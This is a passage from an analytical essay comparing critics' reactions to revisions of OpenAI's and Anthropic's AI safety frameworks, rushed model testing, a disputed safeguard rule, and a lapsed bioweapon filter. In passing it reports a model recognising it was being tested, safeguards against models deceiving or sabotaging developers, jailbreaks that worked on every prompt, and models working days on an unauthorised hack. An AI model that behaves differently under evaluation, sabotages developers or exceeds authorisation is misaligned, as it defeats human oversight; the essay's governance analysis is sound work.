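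OpenAI also narrowed its testing of fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for some purpose. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that if the original model was below the High threshold, a fine-tuned version would ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there was reason to suspect a significant jump in capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the revisions, described the persuasion change and the competitor clause but left out this change.

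Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, spotted it anyway and wrote that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," in a post quoted by Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. He complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. His complaint leaves out the exception for a suspected jump, but he had a point, because OpenAI would have to run at least some tests to find a jump it didn't expect. Adler also said he was happy overall to see the framework updated, since it was probably a lot of work and nobody had strictly required it.

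Goldman and Kahn found that experts disagreed. Several praised OpenAI for clearer risk categories and for paying more attention to models that might copy themselves or evade safeguards. The angriest comments about persuasion came mostly from people outside the catastrophic-risk community. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI and founder of a group that fights manipulated media, wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, called the framework an example of the industry's hubris. But an anonymous AI safety researcher thought it reasonable to deal with persuasion through the terms of service, because persuasion is hard to test for before release and is a vaguer danger than a biological attack.

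Anthropic faced no similar complaint, because it had never promised to track persuasion. In a footnote to the October 2024 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be risky, but said that nobody yet understood the capability well enough for it to make commitments. So from April 2025 neither company's framework covered persuasion, and only OpenAI was criticized for it. People can reasonably object more to removing a protection than to never having had one, but anyone who thinks a safety framework should cover persuasion has the same complaint against both companies.

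### The competitor clauses

Anthropic originally ruled out this sort of excuse. In its 2023 RSP, it said it would measure the danger of its models against a world without other advanced AI systems, so a catastrophic risk from rivals' models wouldn't make it acceptable for Anthropic's to pose one too. It allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency". As Williams and Freund recount, the company might loosen its restrictions if a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, an early comparison of company policies with government guidance, mentioned this exception in passing as "a narrow case".

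Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in October 2024, could allow the company to lower its safeguards if an ordinary competitor had weaker ones. Previously, the policy had required a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe. OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later.

| | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A rival passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this |
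| Added risk | Anthropic reasons that its own contribution would be small | OpenAI must judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise |
| How far safeguards may fall | No stated limit | They must stay more protective than the rival's |
| What the company must do | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate | Acknowledge the change, and share information to show its safeguards are still better |

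OpenAI's clause is stricter on most points. OpenAI had to confirm what a rival had done before acting, while Anthropic could act on a forecast. OpenAI also had to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, whereas Anthropic could in principle have lowered its own to match. However, only Anthropic committed to campaigning for regulation. Each company would have decided for itself whether its conditions were met.

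Critics responded to OpenAI's clause within a day. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone" and concluded that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. In the remarks that Fortune printed, neither mentioned that Anthropic had had a looser version for six months, although Tegmark was criticizing AI companies in general.

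Anthropic's clause seems to have attracted far less notice. It was in a footnote, and Anthropic left it out of its list of the most notable changes in version 2.0, which is reprinted in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Members of the safety community did read the new version critically. In the LessWrong thread *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one commenter compared the rules for a released model that turns out to be more capable than tests had shown, and thought the new ones were slightly worse than the old. Yet when Anthropic dropped the pause commitment altogether in 2026, many people reacted as if the commitment had never had an exception. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic had given the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct that impression.

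This is the best evidence in the history of the two frameworks that similar acts got different treatment, but it isn't good evidence of favouritism. OpenAI put its clause in a bullet point of a public announcement, where reporters and critics were very likely to see it. Anthropic's was in a footnote, and someone who never noticed it wasn't excusing it. If anything, OpenAI drew more criticism because it was open. A critic who knew about both clauses and attacked only OpenAI's would be showing leniency, but none of the people who commented publicly on OpenAI's clause is known to have done that.

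The Anthropic clause later helped the company. Williams and Freund say they worry less than others about the loss of the pause commitment, partly because it had always been conditional. Their reasoning is sound, since removing a weak promise does less harm than removing a strong one. But a loophole that few people had complained about in 2024 made dropping the commitment look like a smaller change.

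### Anthropic's smaller retreats

Anthropic has revised the RSP eight times since 2023. Its changelog is unusually detailed, though it doesn't include everything, as the competitor clause shows.

| Version | What Anthropic loosened or dropped | What it added or clarified |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Broadened the competitor clause; allowed six months between full tests, up from three; stopped treating self-copying ability as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards |
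| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define the next safety level in advance | New thresholds for weapons development and AI research |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the pause commitment and turned stricter future safeguards into industry-wide recommendations | Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals |
| 3.1, April 2026 | | A clearer AI research threshold; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
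| 3.2, April 2026 | | Power for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request outside reviews and approve reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | | A revised threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Let fully unredacted Risk Reports go to as few as 200 employees, where all regular-clearance staff had been entitled to them | A duty to disclose that it has redacted something |

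With version 2.0, Anthropic also admitted that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, explaining that the old deadline had encouraged rushed work. A critic could fairly credit Anthropic for admitting that it missed the deadline and still object to its decision to relax it.

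The promise to define safety levels in advance mattered more. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to working out the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained a model that needed safeguards for ASL-3, the level below. This was meant to stop the company from building a dangerous model before deciding what would count as a more dangerous one. Anthropic withdrew the commitment in version 2.1. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, and it still hadn't set out the ASL-4 warning-sign tests.

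Anthropic did not clearly break its word. It had changed the promise before the release, it had by then described some capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, and it applied ASL-3 as a precaution without having determined that the model needed it. How it announced the change is harder to defend. Anthropic said plainly in the policy's changelog that it had decided not to keep the commitment, because capability thresholds don't fall naturally into levels. But on its public updates page, it described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds, but not the old commitment that this replaced.

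When a journalist pointed out the gap on the day of the release, one forum reader agreed that it was bad and praised the work of exposing it. The reader also insisted that companies which neither admit the risks nor bother with reasonable safeguards are "far worse", and that people must make this very clear. That may well be true, but it has no bearing on whether Anthropic kept its promise. People who complain about leniency have this kind of softened criticism in mind, though a single comment can't show how common it was.

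The security change came about a week before the release of Opus 4. ASL-3 requires protection against theft of the model by most attackers, including the company's own employees. The only insiders that version 2.0 excluded from this requirement were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this "a minor revision, amending a footnote".

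Anthropic gave reasons for the change. The ASL-3 weapons threat depends on many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought this more likely through a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal the model anyway. These arguments are reasonable, but Anthropic made them just as the standard was about to first apply to a real model, and outsiders can't tell whether the analysis or the deadline prompted the change.

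Critics noticed this change. Another forum commenter said that Anthropic had "quietly" weakened its security requirements, the same word that Adler had used about OpenAI a month earlier. Mowshowitz was still criticizing Anthropic for it in 2026. He wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had changed its requirements "somewhat when inconvenient", and that openly breaking a commitment was much better than silently rewriting the policy right before a release. But the two small changes of 2025 never caused as large a scandal as what followed.

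### The end of the pause commitment

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with the pause commitment. Anthropic removed it nine months later in version 3.0, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

Williams and Freund say Anthropic has reversed its starting point. Under the old policy, it began with strict future safeguards and could relax them if competitors did less. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic used to say that at a certain threshold it would have security good enough to stop state hackers from stealing a model, and it now recommends that level of security for the whole industry. It has also dropped its promise to write an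 "affirmative case", an argument that it has dealt with the risks of misbehaviour, once a model can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including a promise of at least ASL-3 protections for models that could help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons. It also promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, one that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic can't yet make as strong a case. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it expects.

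In March 2026, OpenAI's safety framework still contained a rule for stopping development that Anthropic had just deleted from its own. For each of the framework's three categories, OpenAI had undertaken in 2025 to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The promise is limited, though, because OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and in August 2026 it decided to rewrite the framework again.

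The companies also handled nuclear and radiological risks differently. When OpenAI stopped tracking these in 2025, it moved them to a list for further research and explained that much of the relevant knowledge is classified and that fissile material is hard to get. Anthropic removed them in version 3.0, along with its references to cyberattacks, and gave no explanation. Williams and Freund suggested that the company may have come to think these risks are unlikely to end in catastrophe. They may be right, but their interpretation is generous to Anthropic.

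Around the same time, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its obligations under laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic says that the RSP is voluntary and that other documents cover legal definitions and thresholds so that the RSP can focus on the risks the company considers most important. The split presumably makes the RSP easier to change, since revising it needn't affect Anthropic's legal obligations. It also puts the legally binding promises in a document that the safety community has discussed much less. Williams and Freund, who reviewed version 3.0 of the RSP closely, mention the compliance framework in a footnote.

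### Had Anthropic promised anything?

The angriest argument about version 3.0 was over what Anthropic employees had said in the past. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound them to the mast, like Ulysses with the Sirens. He had been pressing them about what he saw as an earlier promise not to advance AI capabilities. Many disputed that promise but told him the RSP was different and that he should hold the company to it.

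As evidence, Habryka cited an old exchange in which someone complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that it was hard to take the person seriously, that they evidently hadn't read the policy, and that he was disappointed by such "exceedingly lazy takes". He quoted Anthropic's commitment, bolded in the original, to pause whenever its ability to scale up models outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. According to Habryka, Anthropic's staff routinely dismissed and insulted people who predicted that the company would just change the policy.

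Hubinger denied that the quotation showed this. He said he had been answering the claim that the RSP drew no clear line. It did draw one, he said, and whether Anthropic might later move it was a separate question. He added that he had always expected RSPs to work mainly by turning into regulation, and that people should now have less faith in them because that looked very unlikely. Habryka answered that a company hasn't committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time.

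Hubinger is right that a policy can state a clear condition and still be open to revision. But he had used the word "commits", which readers would naturally have taken to mean more than a description of current plans. Mowshowitz found Habryka's reading highly convincing. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thought the quotation was a bad example of something that had probably happened. He conceded that the company's tone and many of its employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be. He wrote that this reflected "pretty poor judgement" and counted himself among those at fault.

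Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would at some point force it to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on this, where people trade on how likely they think an event is. By April 2026, traders put the chance at about zero. Mowshowitz counts this against Hubinger, but on its own it proves little. Traders knew by then that Anthropic had dropped the commitment, so the commitment could hardly force a pause any more. A company can also keep such a promise without ever pausing if it always gets its safeguards ready in time.

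Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends the change, but his account gives stronger evidence for Habryka's side. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. People at the company generally understood the old RSP to require security that could keep out state hackers once that happened. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. So by his account, Anthropic removed a commitment that was on course to constrain it.

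Karnofsky thinks this was the right decision. He argues that a company can't know years ahead which safeguards will be worthwhile, so rigid promises may force it to put a lot of work into the wrong ones. Such promises also give its staff a reason to conclude that a model is below a threshold, because admitting otherwise would be so burdensome. He expects that if Anthropic paused alone in the current political climate, it would look deluded and encourage its rivals. He says that a voluntary pause was never a central aim of the RSP idea and that the early proposals included escape clauses. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people a different impression.

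Karnofsky's critics mostly accept his point about incentives but object to the conclusions he draws from it. Karnofsky cites the anger over broken commitments as a further reason not to make any. Mowshowitz argues that public anger was the only thing enforcing the commitments, so Karnofsky is complaining that the mechanism worked. Karnofsky also says that governments find it easier to require what companies already do, which Mowshowitz sees as a reason for companies to commit to more. Williams and Freund agree that no company can solve the problem alone, but think Anthropic should therefore be pushing harder for regulation than it is. I.M.J. McInnis, a LessWrong commenter, said that Anthropic ought to be screaming from the rooftops that incentives were forcing it to give up things that are good for human survival.

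Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge who studies AI governance, asked when Anthropic had decided that the commitments depended on a favourable environment. He said he asked because Anthropic's staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Thomas replied that there had been no single moment of decision. But discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible to staff by January 2025, and drafts close to the final text had circulated for at least three months.

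That reduces the credit Anthropic deserves for candour. Companies can't announce every idea they discuss before making a decision. But in May 2025, at least four months after the discussion began, Anthropic published version 2.2 with the public commitment still in its opening lines and no hint that the company was considering dropping it.

### Which company got the rougher treatment?

Anthropic drew harsher criticism, as far as the named reactions show. Tegmark offers the best comparison because he commented on both companies. In 2025 he accused OpenAI and its competitors of racing to build uncontrollable machines. In 2026 he summed up Anthropic's position as a pledge in 2024 to keep all its safety promises, followed two years later by "Nvm" (never mind). He was scathing both times, and if anything more personal about Anthropic.

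Others went further. Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would feel betrayed if he had ever had any faith in the RSP, and asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. He also said that, as far as he could recall, AI companies that promise to do something safe and expensive later always back out when the time comes, with one partial exception at Google DeepMind. Rob Bensinger, his longtime colleague, wrote that he might have predicted both Anthropic and OpenAI better if he had assumed that many people around effective altruism resembled Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Mowshowitz called the change a "gut punch" and said that Anthropic "importantly broke promises" on which people had relied. He didn't want to hear its employees say "committed" again unless they really were, and thought "intending" was the right word for the new policy.

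Criticism also came from outside this circle. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has long thought that Anthropic worries too much about distant catastrophes and too little about the harm that chatbots do today. She said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it was "open for business". She never accepted that the RSP protected people, so her criticism is weak evidence of whether Anthropic's natural allies were too lenient.

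Some of those allies were. The safety researcher known as davidad said that Anthropic was "doing good here", because racing had become the best strategy for most people now alive as well as for profits. Chris Painter of METR, the evaluator that helped devise RSPs, saw the change as further evidence that society isn't prepared for catastrophic risks from AI. That view places the responsibility on society, although Painter also worried that without fixed thresholds danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Williams and Freund ended up more positive than they began, mainly because they came to value the Risk Reports and the roadmap. They also worried less than others about the lost pause commitment because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. This second reason is odd, because expecting a company to break a promise doesn't make it less troubling when the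 company withdraws the promise.

Even Anthropic's harsh critics asked for little, mostly that people trust the company less. According to Mowshowitz, practically nobody thought that Anthropic should pause just because it had once said it would, if pausing no longer made sense. Habryka wants the company to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he thought it would be strange to do so because of the RSP. He called the old policy unworkable and said Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for having made the promise. Adler responded to OpenAI more mildly and demanded no more than Anthropic's critics did.

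The size of the two changes accounts for much of this difference. OpenAI added a conditional exception, dropped one category of risk and tested some models less, while Anthropic gave up the central promise of its policy. Critics were also more likely to have counted on Anthropic's promise. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees reassured him in 2022 that the company wouldn't push the frontier of AI, and that they pointed to the RSP when that reassurance failed. Nobody in these debates describes taking similar comfort from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It is fair for people to be angrier when a company breaks a promise they relied on more. The higher-bar explanation therefore fits the reaction to version 3.0 well, and the leniency explanation fits it badly.

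Anthropic explained version 3.0 more fully than OpenAI had explained its rewrite. It published its reasoning, Karnofsky answered objections at length, and employees such as Thomas argued with critics in public and admitted fault. This earned the company some goodwill, and Mowshowitz thanked it for saying in advance that it wouldn't keep its word. OpenAI also got some credit for openness from Adler and from Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who found it useful that companies share their thinking on risk. But Anthropic's openness also gave its critics more material. Much of their case rests on old comments by its staff, who had defended the policy on the forums for years.

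The broken promise drew attention away from the new policy itself. Thomas predicted that few people would ask whether version 3.0 was any good, and said he had three significant complaints about it that he didn't expect anyone else to raise. Mowshowitz did review the policy on its merits in a follow-up post, *Dive Into The Details*, but said he paid less attention to the exact wording than he normally would, because the policy is built on flexibility. That flexibility may also mean Anthropic faces less criticism for later changes, since critics can't easily accuse a company of breaking a goal that it never called a commitment.

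One reader who commented on Mowshowitz's first post had lost all faith in Anthropic's public statements, but was still distressed that the community wasn't looking for ways to criticize OpenAI even more loudly. The reader wrote that the community was punishing Anthropic more for breaking its promises than OpenAI for "laughing at the idea of safety". That description is unfair to OpenAI, which at the time still had a written rule for halting development. But the reader had noticed a real problem with the incentives, because a company that had never promised to pause would have avoided the whole dispute.

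## Were rushed releases and missing safeguards judged alike?

When a company rewrites its safety framework, critics can compare the old and new versions. Hurried testing leaves much less evidence, and outsiders usually learn about it only if an employee talks or the company publishes the details. Employees and testers exposed some of OpenAI's shortcuts, while much of what critics know about Anthropic's shortcuts comes from the company's own long reports.

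### Short tests and late reports

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet that date. Employees had received invitations to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. It published GPT-4o's system card in August.

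In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers just days to assess its newest models. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, and one person who took part said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

OpenAI also launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, about three weeks before publishing its system card. It never published one for GPT-4.1, telling TechCrunch that the model wasn't at the frontier. This excuse is partly reasonable, because OpenAI released the stronger o3 two days later with a system card, but accepting it lets a company decide which of its models need a report.

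| Model | Released | Testing time made public | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | About a week for catastrophic risks | System card 87 days later |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | Unknown | System card 23 days later |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | Unknown | No system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Three working days for the UK AI Security Institute | 212-page system card the same day; sabotage report six days later |
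| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 3,526 hours of attacks on its cybersecurity filter, using earlier models | 33-page system card the same day |

Anthropic's closest known equivalent to these delays lasted six days. Anthropic said in the Opus 4.6 system card that it had prepared a separate report on the risk of the model sabotaging its developers' work, and would publish it shortly after launch. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) dates the 53-page report to 11 February. Customers were already using the model by then, but the wait was much shorter than OpenAI's 87 days. OpenAI has a worse record of publishing safety documents late, so critics could complain more about OpenAI without favouring Anthropic.

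### Judgement in place of measurement

The more serious complaint about Opus 4.6 was that Anthropic could no longer measure whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing that threshold would have required an "affirmative case", a requirement that version 3.0 of the RSP soon removed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 acknowledged that the model had outgrown most of the company's automated tests for this ability. In one test of making code run faster, it achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set-up, above the 300-fold mark Anthropic had set for 40 hours of expert work. So Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees. At first, five said that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or was likely to be able to within three months. Anthropic went back to all five and found that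 they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 thought the model could be made into such a replacement within three months.

There was reason to question the five answers, because some of these employees had also said that the model couldn't handle week-long tasks even with help. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers would have triggered the stricter rule, so its check could only move the result in the company's favor. The survey also asked whether replacement was more likely than not. As Mowshowitz pointed out, a company that wants to rule out a danger needs to know whether anyone thinks there is even a 10 percent chance of it.

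Critics reacted within days. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, called the decision crazy and "totally against the spirit of the original RSP". He thought the original commitments would probably have required Anthropic to pause development, and expected the same was true of OpenAI. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz summed up the survey with "Yikes". Ó hÉigeartaigh called the process "objectively nuts" but had some sympathy for Anthropic, because it was asking for outside pressure that nobody was applying.

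METR had access to unpublished material when it examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, three months after the release, concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this claim. METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR depends on Anthropic for access, so its willingness to publish this verdict is evidence against the idea that such groups always judge the company leniently.

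OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6, so the two make an unusually good comparison. OpenAI had to judge whether its model had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. It later said that its experts' judgement had confirmed the result. Both companies cleared a model on a question they couldn't properly measure.

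Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, criticised Anthropic's improvised decision but credited the company with being open about it. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, thought Brown had a valid point but asked why it didn't apply at least equally to OpenAI's judgement about autonomy. Calvin accepted the criticism of both companies, but added that both were at least trying and that xAI and Meta deserved more criticism.

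Mowshowitz also treated the two decisions alike. He thought things were "profoundly not okay" at Anthropic and that OpenAI had done the same. He had previously criticised OpenAI for testing too briefly, and now objected that Anthropic was giving outsiders only days to test. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said it couldn't make a formal assessment in the time it had because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

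Mowshowitz still gave Anthropic credit for its 212 pages, which he called far better than what its competitors publish. He also said he would criticise Anthropic much less if it ran fewer tests or shared less about them. Counting complaints would therefore make the more open company look worse.

### The disputed sentence in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI was also accused of skipping safeguards that its own framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had High capability in cybersecurity, so it treated the model as High, for the first time according to Fortune (2026). The framework then called for protections against misuse by customers and, when OpenAI used the model widely inside the company, protections against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work.

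OpenAI described extensive work on misuse, although its testers still found six jailbreaks that worked on every prompt they tried. It said it reviewed the model's actions inside the company for misbehaviour only after the fact. It acknowledged that this wouldn't prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for internal safeguards, but argued that the standard didn't apply. In a system card note, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

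Within five days of the release, The Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which took effect in January and requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He said the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. Calvin had read the documents too and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Adler and Mowshowitz agreed with him, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on The Midas Project's work.

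OpenAI's defence is weak even if its reading of the sentence is right. It had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but it didn't apply the same caution to autonomy, which it also couldn't measure well. Its system card described the model's results in simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The model could have improved without reaching a threshold for concern, but OpenAI hadn't set one that outsiders could check. As The Midas Project argued, OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

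Anthropic had similarly narrowed its security standard before it launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025. *What could be more topical on the EAF* also lists that change among Anthropic's quiet retreats. Anthropic rewrote its rule before the release, whereas OpenAI left its rule in place and announced a narrower reading of it. That difference matters under SB 53, which allows a company to change its framework but not to ignore it.

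No regulator has publicly settled the dispute, and the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. In July, after OpenAI's models had worked for days on an unauthorised hack, Johnston told Fortune that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026). The July models were newer, so their behaviour doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February, but it shows why critics objected to relying on tests that might miss it.

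### Eleven months without filters

While The Midas Project was accusing OpenAI, Anthropic had a larger gap in its own safeguards that it didn't know about. From May 2025, when Anthropic first turned on its ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026, its biological-weapons classifiers didn't block anything on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate it to help train it. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

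*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) traces the fault to a label meant for internal traffic, which switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. As a result, nobody could spot the problem by reviewing the flags. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic admitted that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about, and it thought such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them.

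Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' side of the conversations for harmful biological content, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but nothing clearly concerning.

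This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic relied on its own model to find the dangerous transcripts and its staff read only 92 of them. The company also argued that building a weapon would take sustained help over weeks, while most of these conversations were short. But the 50,000 contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each (133 million in total), so many of them probably had plenty of chances to come back. Anthropic itself concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

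Anthropic disclosed the gap in its Risk Report on 14 August, about four months after closing it. In February it had rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the contractor platforms, and it now said the rating should have been low. It also disclosed another incident on the same platforms, in which a few contractors had obtained a key that gave them unauthorised access to several models. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from general release because of its hacking ability. An outsider had alerted Anthropic to this incident.

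Most reporters led with something other than the filter gap. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) focused on an unreleased model and on Anthropic's higher estimate of the risk that its models would misbehave. The Next Web argued that the filter gap was more serious than either. A day after publication, the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) said that an eleven-month failure that had also suppressed its own records was "not a minor incident regardless of outcome".

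In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) gave the gap two short paragraphs in a very long review. He objected to the duration and scale of Anthropic's mistakes, and agreed with the company that there were probably others. But he called the report a "moderately positive update" overall. He had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected Anthropic to disclose them all.

These reactions were quick but milder than the response to GPT-5.3-Codex. Someone who didn't know the companies' names would probably call Anthropic's lapse more dangerous, since it gave thousands of outsiders access to unfiltered models, and OpenAI's more deliberate, since OpenAI released its model based on an interpretation of the rules that it knew critics might dispute. Critics could reasonably be harsher on OpenAI because an accident deserves less blame than a decision, but that hardly explains why Anthropic's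 accident got so little attention.

### Why the law came up only once

Nobody appears to have publicly alleged that the filter gap broke SB 53, although the gap continued for a few months after the law took effect. Favouritism could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that OpenAI's critics could compare its conduct with a specific requirement in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's most detailed promises were in the RSP, not in the Frontier Compliance Framework it uses to comply with the law.

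Anthropic says the compliance framework covers biological threats, among others. Gallagher found it much thinner than the RSP, because it sets out levels of risk but doesn't tie binding safeguards to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to comply with. If she is right, Anthropic could face less legal risk for leaving its filters off for months than OpenAI faced over one disputed sentence.

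SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's February rating turned out to be too optimistic. But the law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic knew about the gap in February. A gap with no known victims also would not clearly count as an incident that companies must report to the state. A legal complaint would therefore have been harder to make against Anthropic, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the community was lenient toward the company.

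The Midas Project criticised both companies over how they handled SB 53, so its work doesn't suggest that it spared Anthropic in general. Gallagher wrote that Anthropic's case wasn't the worst she examined but was the most important, because current laws can't deal with a company that makes its binding promises vague. She wrote this months before anyone outside Anthropic knew about the filters, so it isn't evidence of how the group judged that lapse.

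### What should owning up earn?

Mowshowitz said that Anthropic's disclosure softened his verdict. He was grateful for the Risk Report and thought it much better to hear about the failures than not, but he added the condition that Anthropic hadn't left out something worse. This is sensible, because revealing an embarrassing mistake gives people some reason to trust a company's other statements but doesn't make the mistake less dangerous.

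OpenAI, like Anthropic, disclosed some of the evidence against itself. The Midas Project built its case partly on a note that OpenAI had published on the day of the release. In February, Mowshowitz said that SB 53 was in effect punishing OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not having met them, though he still thought that OpenAI had broken its framework. The main difference was that Anthropic admitted that its safeguards had failed, while OpenAI denied that it had needed the missing safeguards at all. Critics can fairly be harsher about a failure that a company won't acknowledge, since the company may well repeat it.

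Anthropic was also partly obliged to disclose the failure. Version 3.0 of its RSP had committed it to regular Risk Reports, and a report that left out a known eleven-month failure would have been misleading. Anthropic still chose when to disclose the failure and which other incidents to redact. It asked Claude to review the report before publication, and Claude objected that the company had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' behaviour. Anthropic published the objection but kept the redaction.

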